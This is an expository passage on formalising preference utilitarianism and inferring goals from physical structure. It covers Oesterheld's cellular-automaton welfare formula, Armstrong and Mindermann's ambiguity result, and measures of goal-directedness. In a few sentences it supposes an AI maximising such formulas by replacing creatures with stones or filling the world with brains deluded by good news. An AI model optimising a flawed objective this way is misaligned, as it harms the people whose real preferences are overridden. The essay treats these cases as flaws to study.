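### A world made of cells

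He needs a model of physics to say exactly what "everything" covers, and he chooses the simplest kind he can find, a cellular automaton. This is a world made of cells that change state in discrete time steps according to a fixed rule. The best-known example is John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on an infinite square grid where each cell is live or dead. A live cell stays live if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are.

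Oesterheld generalises this to what he calls a cellular system, a triple $(C, S, d)$:

- $C$ is a countable set of cells.
- $S$ is a finite set of states that a cell can be in.
- $d$ is a function that takes the state of the whole world at one time step and returns its state at the next.

The cells don't have to form a grid, and a cell's next state may depend on cells far away. The system is deterministic, mainly because that keeps the notation simple.

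A space is any finite set of cells, and a structure assigns a state to every cell in a space. For example, a three-by-three square of cells in the Game of Life is a space. If the middle row is live and the cells around it are dead, the live cells form a column at the next step and a row again one step later. This pattern is called a blinker. The row and the column are two of the $2^9 = 512$ possible structures on the space.

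The formalisation doesn't require our universe to be a cellular automaton, though some physicists and computer scientists have suggested that it may be. Cellular automata are a useful setting because everyday intuition gives very little help with them. Someone looking at a screen of live and dead cells can't tell where the agents are, so any criterion for finding them has to be exact.

Oesterheld's broad definition of a structure also avoids the need to pick out a candidate system first, a step that other formal work faces. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) offers a way to check whether a physical system's dynamics are consistent with the beliefs and goals of a rational agent. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the state of its surroundings.) But the check applies to a system that somebody has already picked out, and the paper notes that we may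 need to clarify how to obtain such a candidate from a causally closed universe. Oesterheld treats every finite region at every time step as a candidate, so even a world of nine cells has 511 non-empty candidate regions at each time step. In our world, the candidates include a brain, a stone, and a region made up of half the brain and a piece of the wall behind it.

### Inferring a goal from a structure

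Oesterheld suggests thinking about how we would find out what a very odd organism wants. We could put it into different environments and watch what it does to them. If some quantity increases wherever we put the organism, the organism seems to want more of that quantity.

This needs two qualifications. Entropy rises almost everywhere, with or without the organism, so a rise in entropy isn't evidence of what the organism wants. Some goals are also so complicated or specific that we should doubt them from the start, even if they fit what we see.

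Bayes' theorem can take account of both. A utility function $u$ is the hypothesis and the structure is the data. Let $str@i$ be the event that the structure $str$ exists at time step $i$. Then

$$P(u \mid str@i) = \frac{P(str@i \mid u)\,P(u)}{P(str@i)}.$$

A purely physical world contains only the structure, with no "true intentions" behind it to discover, so it's not obvious what $u$ is a hypothesis about. Oesterheld therefore equates "$u$ is the goal of this structure" with "someone whose goal was to maximise $u$ chose this structure". The second statement describes a process that could have produced the data, as a statistical model should. An archaeologist reasons similarly when she asks what goal would have made an unfamiliar tool's shape a good choice for its maker. Nobody chose a human brain, but we can imagine someone choosing it and ask which goals would have made it a good choice.

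The likelihood $P(str@i \mid u)$ is then the probability that an approximately rational chooser who wants to maximise $u$ would put this structure here at step $i$. Structures better suited to $u$ get a higher likelihood. Oesterheld doesn't define "approximately rational" exactly, but *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives a simple way to do so, with a chooser who takes a best option with probability $1 - \epsilon$ and otherwise picks at random among the rest.

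For any given goal, the likelihoods of all the structures that could fill the space at that step must add up to 1, which stops the method from treating every rise in entropy as a sign that someone wanted it. Suppose a region could hold 1,000 structures, of which 990 would raise entropy equally well. Someone who wants entropy and never makes a mistake picks each of those 990 with a probability of 1 in 990, while someone who wants nothing picks each of the 1,000 with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Finding one of the 990 is therefore almost no evidence that entropy was the goal.

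Oesterheld says that a full definition of the likelihood seems to require resolving the dispute over what rational choice is. Under causal decision theory, an agent weighs the effects of its choice. Under evidential decision theory, it weighs everything its choice is evidence for, including past events. The difference is hard to avoid here because, in a deterministic world, the structure at step $i$ follows from the state one step earlier, so a different structure could be there only if the past had been different or the rule had failed. A full definition would also have to settle how much the chooser knows about the rest of the world, because $P(str@i \mid u)$ refers only to the structure and the time.

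The prior $P(u)$ is meant to express how plausible a goal is before we look at any structure. It isn't meant to rule out evil or banal goals. Oesterheld suggests Ray Solomonoff's prior, which makes a hypothesis less probable the more symbols it takes to describe in some programming language. In its usual form, each extra bit halves the probability. He concedes that the priors are ultimately subjective, so his formula is a family of formulas, one for each choice of prior and likelihood.

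The time index is needed because a structure specifies which cells it occupies but not when. For example, a blinker on its nine cells is the same structure at step 0 and step 2. Without the index, if a brain's exact state recurred in the same place a thousand years later, both brains would get the same utility function. Because that function applies to the whole history, the earlier brain could not prefer its own comfort without also preferring the later brain's.

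Oesterheld considers scoring only the part of the history from the structure's own time onwards. The two brains could then share a utility function and still want different things. He rejects this because of Newcomb's paradox, in which a reliable predictor has already filled a box or left it empty, depending on what it expected you to choose. If the past can in this sense depend on a present choice, a utility function shouldn't leave the past out. Doing so would also remove preferences about the past, such as the wish that the last dinosaur died on a Tuesday.

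The formula infers Ann's goals separately at each time step, so nothing in it links her inferred goals at noon to those a moment later. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) study when attributions made at different times are consistent. They describe a system by how it would respond to any sequence of inputs, and attribute to it an imagined environment and an event that it is trying to bring about there. They prove that if the system's behaviour is optimal for such an attribution, it remains optimal for an updated version of that attribution after the next input and output. The update follows Bayes' rule but also assumes that the system hasn't succeeded yet, because if it had, what it does next would make no difference to the goal. The result can fail for systems with too little memory. Oesterheld has no comparable theorem, so in his formula a person's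 inferred goals could in principle change from one step to the next without any change in how she would behave.

### From one structure to the whole world

Oesterheld defines the welfare of a single structure in a history $h$ as

$$U_{str@i} = \sum_u P(u \mid str@i)\,u(h).$$

The formula looks like Dewey's, but Dewey's agent is uncertain about a fact it may learn from Ann's answer. Oesterheld says that no actual utility corresponds to his expected utility, and that we only imagine there is a real utility function to find. Suppose Ann's complete brain state supports $U_1$ and $U_2$ equally. Her welfare at that moment is then the equal-weight average of the two, and no answer she gives could show that one of them was the real one. An agent might still learn something by asking her, but only because it doesn't know her brain state.

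The global welfare function adds up the welfare of all structures at all times:

$$W(h) = \sum_i \sum_{str@i} \sum_u P(u \mid str@i)\,u(h).$$

The first sum runs over time steps, the second over the structures that $h$ contains at each step, and the third over every possible utility function. There are uncountably many utility functions, and a sum over them can converge only if all but countably many terms are zero. Solomonoff's prior ensures this because it gives zero probability to every uncomputable function. The other two sums may still diverge in an endless world.

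Unlike the plain weighted sum $\sum_n w_n\,u_n(h)$, this formula has no list of individuals and no explicit weights. A structure influences the ranking to the extent that its probability falls on utility functions that distinguish between histories. Oesterheld sets aside the problem of putting those functions on a common scale and hopes that applying the same procedure to every structure is fair enough.

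The procedure does count people unequally, though. It reads preferences at every time step, so someone who lives for eighty years enters the sum about twice as often as someone who lives for forty. It also counts overlapping regions separately. Ann's brain, her brain minus one cell, and her brain plus a cell of the air beside it are three structures, and presumably all three get nearly the same utility functions.

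### Why stones should drop out

A stone occupies a finite set of cells, so the sum includes it too. Oesterheld requires the probabilities $P(u \mid str@i)$ over utility functions to add up to 1 for every structure, whether it is a stone or a human brain. He expects nearly all of the stone's probability to go to constant functions, which give every history the same number and so express no preference. If the stone's term is the same in every history, it can't affect which history is better.

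He also describes a model in which each utility function is a separate yes-or-no hypothesis. A structure could then have several utility functions or none, just as a patient can have several diseases or none. He chose the single distribution instead, so a structure without preferences has to be represented as indifferent.

The following example, which is not Oesterheld's, shows the arithmetic. A region can hold one of four structures, and the only outcome that matters is whether a lamp ends up on. Of the three candidate utility functions, "on" gives a history 1 if the lamp ends up on and 0 otherwise, "off" does the reverse, and "indifferent" always gives 0. The table shows the prior of each function and the probability that a chooser with that function would pick each structure.

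| Utility function | Prior | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ | $s_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Off | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Indifferent | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Structure $s_1$ is best for turning the lamp on, and $s_2$ is best for turning it off. Structures $s_3$ and $s_4$ are the stones. The likelihoods follow the rule from Orseau and colleagues with $\epsilon = 0.3$, and the indifferent chooser picks at random.

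For $s_1$, multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.14, 0.02 and 0.15, for a total of 0.31. Dividing by the total gives posterior probabilities of about 0.452 for "on", 0.065 for "off" and 0.484 for "indifferent". For $s_3$, the products are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.15, and the posteriors are about 0.105, 0.105 and 0.789.

The welfare of $s_1$ is therefore 0.452 if the lamp ends up on and 0.065 if it ends up off. The difference, 0.387, is its net stake in the lamp. The welfare of $s_3$ is 0.105 either way, so its net stake is zero. Most of its probability is on indifference, and the rest is split evenly between two goals that cancel out.

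The stone is ruled out easily because the list of candidate utility functions is short. The full sum includes every utility function. For any stone, one of these assigns 1 to histories in which exactly this stone lies here at step $i$, and 0 to all others. A chooser with that goal would almost certainly pick the stone. McGregor and colleagues prove a similar result for behaviour. For any deterministic pattern of behaviour, there is some goal for which only that pattern is optimal, since we can always imagine an environment in which the slightest deviation leads to failure. They suspect that such an explanation is rarely if ever useful.

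Oesterheld relies on the simplicity prior to give little weight to tailor-made goals of this kind. Judging by some rough numbers, which are again only illustrative, this seems to work for disordered stones but not for orderly ones. A region of 20 two-state cells can hold $2^{20}$ structures, about a million, and an indifferent chooser picks each with probability $2^{-20}$. Suppose the constant function takes 5 bits to describe, and the tailor-made function takes 15 bits plus a description of the pattern.

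If the pattern is random, describing it takes another 20 bits. The tailor-made goal then has a prior of $2^{-35}$ and a likelihood of about 1. Indifference has a prior of $2^{-5}$ and a likelihood of $2^{-20}$, for a product of $2^{-25}$, so it is about a thousand times as probable. But if all 20 cells are in the same state, describing the pattern might take only 3 bits. The tailor-made goal's prior then rises to $2^{-18}$, making it 128 times as probable as indifference. On these figures, a uniform block such as a crystal would count as having a strong preference for being exactly where it is. Oesterheld doesn't say how an indifferent chooser picks, and a different assumption about this could change the result.

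Orseau and colleagues avoid this difficulty by comparing the goal-based description of a system with a better alternative. They start with even odds that any system is an agent or a device, then use Bayes' rule to update those odds on the system's behaviour. They describe an agent by the function it optimises and a device by how its outputs depend on its inputs. Their informal examples come from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose "intentional stance" means predicting a thing by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws predict the path directly. A thermostat is about equally simple to describe either way. The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo is much simpler to describe as an agent that wants to win at Go than as a device, which would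 require an enormous list of numbers.

Oesterheld's formula compares a goal only with indifference, which predicts every structure equally badly. A device hypothesis could explain a crystal by how crystals grow. However, Orseau and colleagues assume a clearly identified system with known inputs and outputs, and a bare description of cells provides neither.

Oesterheld doesn't expect his formula to exclude everything simpler than an animal. He draws on essays by Brian Tomasik, who thinks that having preferences is a matter of degree. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, Tomasik gives an extremely small weight to a thermostat's "preference" for 22.5 degrees. He would probably rather thwart ten million thermostats than leave one mouse shivering for 30 seconds. He also wonders whether microscopic processes that behave a little like thermostats could dominate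 the total by sheer number, though he thinks their simplicity may count against them. Oesterheld also worries that trivial agents with trivial preferences could dominate, and adds that this is difficult to check because nobody can compute his formula.

### When a constant stops being harmless

In the lamp example, the constant 0 represented indifference, but the constant 2 would represent it equally well. A chooser who gives every history a 2 has no more reason to pick $s_1$ than one who gives every history a 0, so the likelihoods and posteriors stay the same, but the welfare values change.

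| Structure in the region | Lamp | Welfare if indifferent = 0 | Welfare if indifferent = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | on | 0.452 | 1.419 |
| $s_1$ | off | 0.065 | 1.032 |
| $s_3$ | on or off | 0.105 | 1.684 |

With the constant at 0, this region scores highest when it contains $s_1$ and the lamp ends up on. With the constant at 2, a world with $s_3$ scores 1.68, while a world with a satisfied $s_1$ scores 1.42. An agent that maximised this total would replace the creature with the stone, because the stone is more clearly indifferent and indifference is worth 2. The stone scores higher once the constant exceeds about 1.13.

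All constant functions have the same likelihood for any given structure, so no evidence can tell us which constant is right. Their relative probabilities come entirely from the prior. A simplicity prior gives more probability to constants that are shorter to write in the chosen programming language, which seems a poor reason to prefer stones to creatures or the reverse.

Oesterheld mentions in a footnote that utilities could be restricted to the interval from 0 to 1, which would prevent infinite utilities and allow normalisation. This rules out the constant 2 but not the constant 1. With indifference at 1, a satisfied $s_1$ scores 0.935, only slightly more than the stone's 0.895, while a frustrated $s_1$ scores far less, at 0.548. The stone isn't neutral with every constant at 0 either, because it still adds 0.105 wherever it exists, more than the 0.065 from a frustrated $s_1$.

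To make the stone add exactly nothing, we could assign 0.5 to "on" and −0.5 to "off", instead of 1 and 0, and keep indifference at 0. Then $s_3$ scores 0, and $s_1$ scores about 0.19 when satisfied and −0.19 when frustrated. This seems sensible for a lamp, but it requires choosing a zero level. Hammond treated that choice as a moral judgement about who should exist, and Oesterheld's inference from physical structure doesn't supply it.

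Constant functions are therefore harmless only when the histories being compared contain the same structures. In the full sum, two different histories never do, because every finite region counts as a structure, and two histories with the same structures in the same places at every step would be the same history. For example, the lamp when it is on is a different structure from the lamp when it is off.

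The number of structures does stay the same, because each region holds exactly one at each step. So in this formula nobody joins or leaves the world. One structure replaces another, and the constants affect the comparison whenever the two assign different probabilities to indifference.

### Believing that one's preferences are satisfied

So far, a structure's welfare has depended on how the history actually goes. The woman whose brother is safe has her preference satisfied even if she thinks he has drowned. In a short 2018 preprint, *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-being in Physicalist World Models*, Oesterheld keeps his method for inferring preferences but defines welfare as the extent to which someone believes her preferences are satisfied. Philosophers have defended this view under several names, including attitudinal hedonism and subjective desire satisfactionism.

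For this he has to read beliefs off the physical world as well. His idea is that brain states usually carry traces of the events that led to them. If an intelligent agent's physical state usually occurs in histories in which some claim is true, then the agent should believe the claim, and probably does, even if it happens to be false this time. The hedonic welfare of an agent $a$ at step $i$ is

$$H_{a@i} = \sum_u P(u \mid a@i)\,E[u(h) \mid a].$$

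$E[u(h) \mid a]$ replaces the actual utility $u(h)$. It is the utility we would expect if we knew only that the history contains $a$. This second factor has no time index because an agent may not know what time it is.

Oesterheld's example is Anna, whose main goal in life is to preserve the environment. Her brain holds traces of the books and statistics she has studied about it, her visits to conservation areas and the Arctic, and her conversations with experts and politicians. If those traces suggest that the environment is in a bad state, the formula counts her as unhappy. By the same reasoning, the woman who remembers being told that her brother drowned would be badly off, since most histories that contain such a memory also contain a drowning.

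The lamp example shows how large the change is. Suppose the lamp ends up on in 90 per cent of the histories that contain $s_1$, weighted by their probability. With indifference at 0, the hedonic welfare of $s_1$ is $0.9 \times 0.452 + 0.1 \times 0.065$, or about 0.41, whether or not the lamp ends up on in this history. Only the structures now matter, so an agent that maximised the sum of $H$ could fill the world with brains that believe good news, provided such brains normally occur where the news is true, and leave the rest of the world as it was. This is close to the self-delusion that Hibbard wanted to prevent, but the agent would be deluding others instead of itself.

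Oesterheld lists ways in which his formula fails to capture attitudinal hedonism, though he doesn't discuss whether that theory is right. The most serious is that a brain contains far more information than its owner can use. An ideal observer might deduce from the arrangement of Anna's atoms that her preferences are almost certainly satisfied, even though Anna has no idea that they are. He thinks that treating agents as rational is not immediately refuted as a way to infer their preferences, but that it seems to fail for inferring their beliefs. A better method might use only the algorithm that a brain runs, but it is difficult to say which algorithm a physical system is running.

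People also draw the wrong conclusions from information they do have. Bob knows the local accident rate and how much he drives, which together imply a 0.01 per cent chance that he will die in a car crash next year. Like most people, he neglects base rates and thinks he is a better driver than average, so he puts the chance at 0.0001 per cent. He feels safer than he has reason to, and is therefore happier than the formula implies.

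Finally, the formula gives old beliefs as much weight as new ones. Winning the lottery makes someone very happy, but after she has known for years that she is rich, that knowledge adds little to her happiness. Oesterheld considers counting only recent changes in belief. He cites a similar definition by Mayank Daswani and Jan Leike for reinforcement learners, which counts them as happy when rewards and observations are better than they expected. But those agents already have a reward system. If we start from physics alone, we first have to decide which earlier structure was the same person, and that requires a theory of personal identity. Oesterheld instead suggests giving more weight to whatever the agent is currently thinking about. People mostly think about what is new, which might explain why the lottery winner's happiness fades.

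## Which systems have preferences, and whether they can be inferred

Oesterheld's formula assumes that a thing's preferences can be inferred from its physical structure. In a critical essay on preference utilitarianism, niplav (2023) divides this inference into two problems: identifying which physical structures have preferences (the identification problem) and locating the preferences within those structures (the location problem).

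Behaviour alone solves neither problem. If a system wants whatever its behaviour brings about, then every physical system has preferences, and one that has come to rest, such as a marble at the bottom of a bowl, has satisfied all of them. niplav calls this clearly nonsensical, but economists reason about people in much the same way when they take a person's "revealed preferences" to be whatever her choices maximise. On that view none of her choices can be a mistake, so we could never say that she missed something she wanted and could have had.

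Our intuitions about what counts as an agent don't settle the matter either. Evolution looks a bit like an agent that wants to copy DNA, but niplav doubts that this obliges us to spend much of our resources on copying and storing DNA. Even when we are sure that something has preferences, we still have to find them. Ann's brain may contain both a craving for a cigarette and a resolution to give up smoking, and a complete scan of it wouldn't show which one to count as her preference.

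### Bottle caps and livers

One natural definition is that a system optimises a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or acting randomly. In *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, Filan includes a definition by Oesterheld among those of this type, and argues that they classify too many things as optimisers. A bottle cap meets them because it keeps far more water in the bottle than there would be without it, but it is only a rigid object that somebody designed for that purpose.

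Filan concedes that this example isn't very compelling, because "a rigid object of this shape" is a simpler description than any goal. His liver is a harder case. It is complicated, and if it behaved very differently, he would die and stop earning money. Given how the rest of his body works, it's hard to think of anything the liver could do that would make him richer. Yet it seems wrong to say that his liver is optimising his bank balance.

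A commenter replied that a superintelligent bottle cap determined to stay on would do so in far more situations, including hostile ones, than an ordinary cap. This suggests testing a system in many environments instead of one. But in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan points out that comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the system can also leave out real optimisers. For example, a woman might tend a stove all night to keep a cabin warm, not knowing that an electric heater would have come on if she had stopped. The cabin is no warmer than it would have been without her, but keeping it warm was her goal.

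Filan concludes that a good definition should refer to the algorithm inside the system. In a later review of his post, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had found such a definition.

### One action, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, set aside the identification problem by assuming that we have already found a human being. They also assume that we know exactly what she would do in every situation. They call this complete pattern of behaviour her policy, and ask whether we can infer what she wants from it.

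Her behaviour depends on two things we can't see. One is her reward function $R$, which scores each action in each situation between −1 and 1. The other is her planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy and so contains all her rationality and biases. We can learn from the evidence only that $p(R) = \pi$, where $\pi$ is her policy.

Suppose, for example, that Ann can have tea or coffee and takes the tea. At least three explanations fit.

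| Explanation | Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | What a helper should bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Takes the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Anti-rational | Takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Coffee |
| Indifferent | Takes tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Either |

The same constructions work for everything Ann ever does. The rational explanation assigns a reward of 1 to whichever action she takes in each situation and 0 to the rest. The anti-rational explanation reverses both the rewards and the planner. The indifferent explanation writes her whole policy into the planner and leaves the rewards at zero. Because this planner ignores the rewards, it is compatible with any reward function, so Ann might detest tea and take it anyway.

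Watching Ann for longer wouldn't remove this ambiguity, since the argument already assumes we know her whole policy. It differs from two better-known ambiguities. One is the choice of scale, which doesn't matter while we consider Ann alone. The other is that several goals can fit the behaviour of a perfectly rational agent, but we could in principle tell them apart by observing the agent in enough different environments.

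A helper that picks the wrong explanation can do great harm. Its regret is the gap between the best result it could have achieved and the one it did achieve. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a theorem about corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever the helper does, its regret for some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible. Every reward function is compatible with Ann's behaviour, so nothing she does can rule out that reward function.

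### Why simplicity doesn't choose the right one

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that this doesn't work for inferring preferences. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function together by the length of the shortest program that produces both.

No compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of Ann's policy, because running the planner on the rewards recovers the policy. The three explanations above need little more than the policy and a few extra instructions, so they are among the shortest pairs. A sensible explanation of what Ann wants and where she goes wrong has to contain more information than they do.

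For this last step they use research on human bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of such people has to specify the size of the bias for each product. It also has to assume a view of what is rational where people disagree. Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais problem described earlier, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. We can't tell from Ann's behaviour which of these people is right about her.

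Suppose, for illustration, that Ann's policy takes 1,000,000 bits to describe, the indifferent explanation takes 1,000,100 bits, and a sensible explanation takes 1,001,100 bits. Under a prior that halves the probability with each extra bit, the indifferent explanation is $2^{1000}$ times as probable as the sensible one.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the third step is a conjecture. They can't prove it because nobody has an exact definition of a sensible explanation, and anyone who did would probably have solved the problem already. However, one of their results doesn't depend on it. If we take any explanation and reverse both the planner and the rewards, the new explanation predicts the same behaviour and is about equally complex. Even a small difference in complexity can matter, since if the two reversals add ten bits, the original is roughly a thousand times as probable. But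 in a programming language built around minimising, the reversed version could be shorter, so which explanation is more probable would depend on the language rather than on Ann.

Other measures of simplicity seem to do no better. Requiring only the reward function to be simple favors the indifferent explanation, whose rewards are all zero, while requiring only the planner to be simple favors the other two. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude them either.

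Oesterheld's formula avoids this ambiguity by assuming that an approximately rational chooser picked each structure. It allows for many utility functions but, in effect, only one kind of planner, so it would imply that Ann wants tea. But it may then count systematic mistakes as preferences. For example, it could assign a preference for being ill to the person from an earlier section who wants a slice of cherry pie that will make her ill.

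### Assumptions that could narrow the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and that these judgements often agree. They infer that humans must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and that nobody could learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions. If we could find a small set of them, an AI system might be able to infer the rest from data.

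Researchers usually assume noisy rationality, which means that people make random errors but choose better options more often than worse ones. This works if Ann occasionally picks up the wrong jar, but fails if she means to save money every month and never does, because researchers would infer that she prefers not to save. Some have therefore included particular biases in their models, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred the biases and the preferences together. How well this works depends on whether they have included the right biases.

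Another approach is to trust what people say about how they want their lives to go. The forum post *What is ambitious value learning?* defines ambitious value learning as learning, from human behaviour, a utility function good enough for an AI system to do better by people than they could do themselves. To improve on people's choices, the system needs a model of their mistakes. In the comments, one commenter suggests first learning how people want their lives to go while they work out their values. The author replies that this amounts to assuming that people can be mistaken in anything they do except when they talk about how they want their lives to go. The author thinks this assumption is better than most models of human mistakes, but the commenter says he is almost certainly mistaken about how he wants his own life to go.

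People's stated values also vary with trivial matters such as question order. In *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues treat stated preferences as evidence and infer the utilities behind them with a model of how humans choose. This is more realistic, but it makes the model of human choice the normative assumption.

de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, looks to psychology. Suppose Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label, and if we already know that he hates anchovies, a mistake is more likely. De Font-Reaulx wants to use the same kind of reasoning to get from some of a person's values to others. He is confident that a cousin of Emmanuel Macron's would not want a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never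 seen the cousin react to one, because a scorpion would threaten other things that people nearly always value.

He proposes calculating the value of an outcome by adding any value it has in itself to the difference it makes to other outcomes. His example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she doesn't want the flu. Suppose, for illustration, that flu is worth −10 to her and the vaccine lowers her risk from 20 to 5 per cent. Being vaccinated is then worth $-0.5 - (-2) = 1.5$. An ordinary utility function could record the 1.5 but not the reason for it. If the vaccine stopped working, a method that had learned only "Miriam values being vaccinated" would keep vaccinating her.

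This seems a good way to extend what we know about a person to new situations, which a utility function over world histories needs. It does less to resolve the ambiguity in the table, because it assumes that people choose means they believe suit their ends, and it would work equally well on an Ann whose values were all reversed. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what an AI system should do for someone who values smoking only because he falsely believes it is nearly harmless.

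Finally, we could look inside the person's head, as Filan would prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a woman called Alice playing poker with Bob. She has a full house, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls, and her choice has two possible explanations. She might want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she might be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his manner that he has the better hand. If we could read her algorithm, we would see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it called because she was likely to win or likely to lose. But that is easy only if somebody has correctly labelled the algorithm's variables, and the variables in a brain are not labelled.

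Armstrong later proposed a research agenda for constructing a utility function from a person's preferences. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong*, the AI system does most of the inferring, and humans supply the assumptions, definitions and method. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that utility functions ignore the possibility that some human values are incommensurable, and that preferences leave out much of what those values mean to people. If so, even perfectly inferred preferences would not fully capture human values.

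### Measuring goal-directedness

Several researchers have tried to measure how far a system pursues goals, which would help with the identification problem. Orseau and colleagues tested their comparison of agents with devices, described in the previous section, on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They defined an agent as something trying to reach one of the balloons, and a device as a table of reactions that determined the next move from the last move and whatever was in front of the triangle.

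When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description was more than a hundred million times as probable as the agent description. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description was about 940 times as probable. The method still identified an agent when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. It also identified an agent when the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another, but only if the agent description allowed occasional changes of goal.

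These results depend on the short list of goals and the simple devices. In their general theory, Orseau and colleagues consider every computable device, including programs that contain a planner and a goal. Any agent can therefore be described as a device with only a slightly longer description, just as any version of Ann can be explained as indifferent. They suggest penalising devices that take a long time to compute. Because this penalty doesn't count the time agents spend planning, everything may then look like an agent, so they suggest a further penalty on goals to compensate.

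MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how well a goal predicts behaviour, compared with guessing at random. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. Given a utility function $U$, they construct a range of model agents that pursue $U$ with different degrees of competence and are otherwise as random as possible. For a single choice, such an agent takes action $a$ with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta U(a)}$, where a higher $\beta$ means greater competence. The score of a policy $\pi$ is

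$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\, E_\pi\Big[\sum_t \Big(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\Big)\Big],$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is the model agent, $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action taken and $n$ is the number of actions available.

Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best model agent also does so 80 per cent of the time, and the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's moves is −0.50. The average for random guessing is −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, and one that moves at random has an MEG of 0.

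A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues point out that, by their measure, an agent that minimises a utility function is just as goal-directed as one that maximises it. They could make the score negative when the system does worse than chance, but this would assume that Ann is not anti-rational.

In their experiments, an agent crossed a windy grid to reach a goal beside a cliff. As they made its moves more random, its MEG fell towards zero. Its MEG for the true goal also fell when they made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing the goal. When they let the algorithm search for the utility function, the score stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that valued only those squares explained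 its path better than the true goal did.

MEG also depends on which outcomes the researchers consider. Any deterministic policy gets the highest possible score if the "goal" can be to take the actions the policy takes, which brings back the tailor-made goals of the previous section. The score is always zero for an outcome that the system can't affect. This is sensible for a measure of agency, but it excludes preferences that preference utilitarians want to count, such as the wish that a stranger has recovered from an illness.

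In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) sought a measure of goal-directedness that is easier to compute. They compare how likely a policy would be if someone had picked a random goal and found a nearly optimal policy for it with how likely it would be if someone had picked the policy itself at random. In small artificial worlds, policies that often stayed where they were looked less goal-directed, which is the opposite of treating a system at rest as fully satisfied. Xu and Rivera also trained classifiers on the internal activations of the language model LLaMA-2-7B. The classifiers could distinguish versions of the model trained on one token of each text from versions trained on all of them, including on a second set of maths problems. Xu and Rivera liken this difference in training to the difference between distant and immediate rewards, though the analogy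 is loose.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a language model's performance on assigned tasks with what it could achieve by fully using its abilities. A score of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A model that measures blocks badly will not build the tallest tower, but it can still score 1 if it does as well as its measurements allow. This separates effort from skill, but it doesn't show what preferences a model has when nobody has given it a task.

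According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a goal can be identified from behaviour only if the observer sees everything and designs the test environments, and the agent maximises its utility perfectly and carries its goal over to new environments without error. These conditions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models, so the authors look for representations of the goal inside the model.

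### Kosoy's search for the user

The researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a design that starts from physics, as Oesterheld does, but looks for programs instead of regions of space. She calls it PreDCA, for "precursor detection, classification and assistance". The AI system first works out which programs the universe is running. Roughly, a program is running if the physical world would be different had the program given a different output. The system then infers a utility function for each program $G$ that behaves like an agent, using weights of the form

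$$\frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr_\pi[\,U(\pi) \ge U(G)\,]}.$$

Here $K(U)$ is the length in bits of the shortest description of $U$, and the denominator is the probability that a randomly chosen policy would do at least as well as $G$. A utility function gets a large weight if it is simple and hard to do well on by luck. The system then looks for its own precursors, the agents without which it would not exist, and narrows these down to whoever is likely to be its user. Its goal is to maximise that user's utility.

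Like Oesterheld's, the formula trades off simple goals against good fit, and it assumes that agents are good at getting what they want. A reversed utility function gets almost no weight, because nearly any random policy would do better on it than the agent does. Kosoy acknowledges that the definition of a precursor may have serious conceptual holes. Critics also worry about hypothetical beings that simulate the AI system and arrange to be mistaken for its user. The proposal is meant to find one or a few users, whereas preference utilitarianism has to find everyone.

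### One person, many structures

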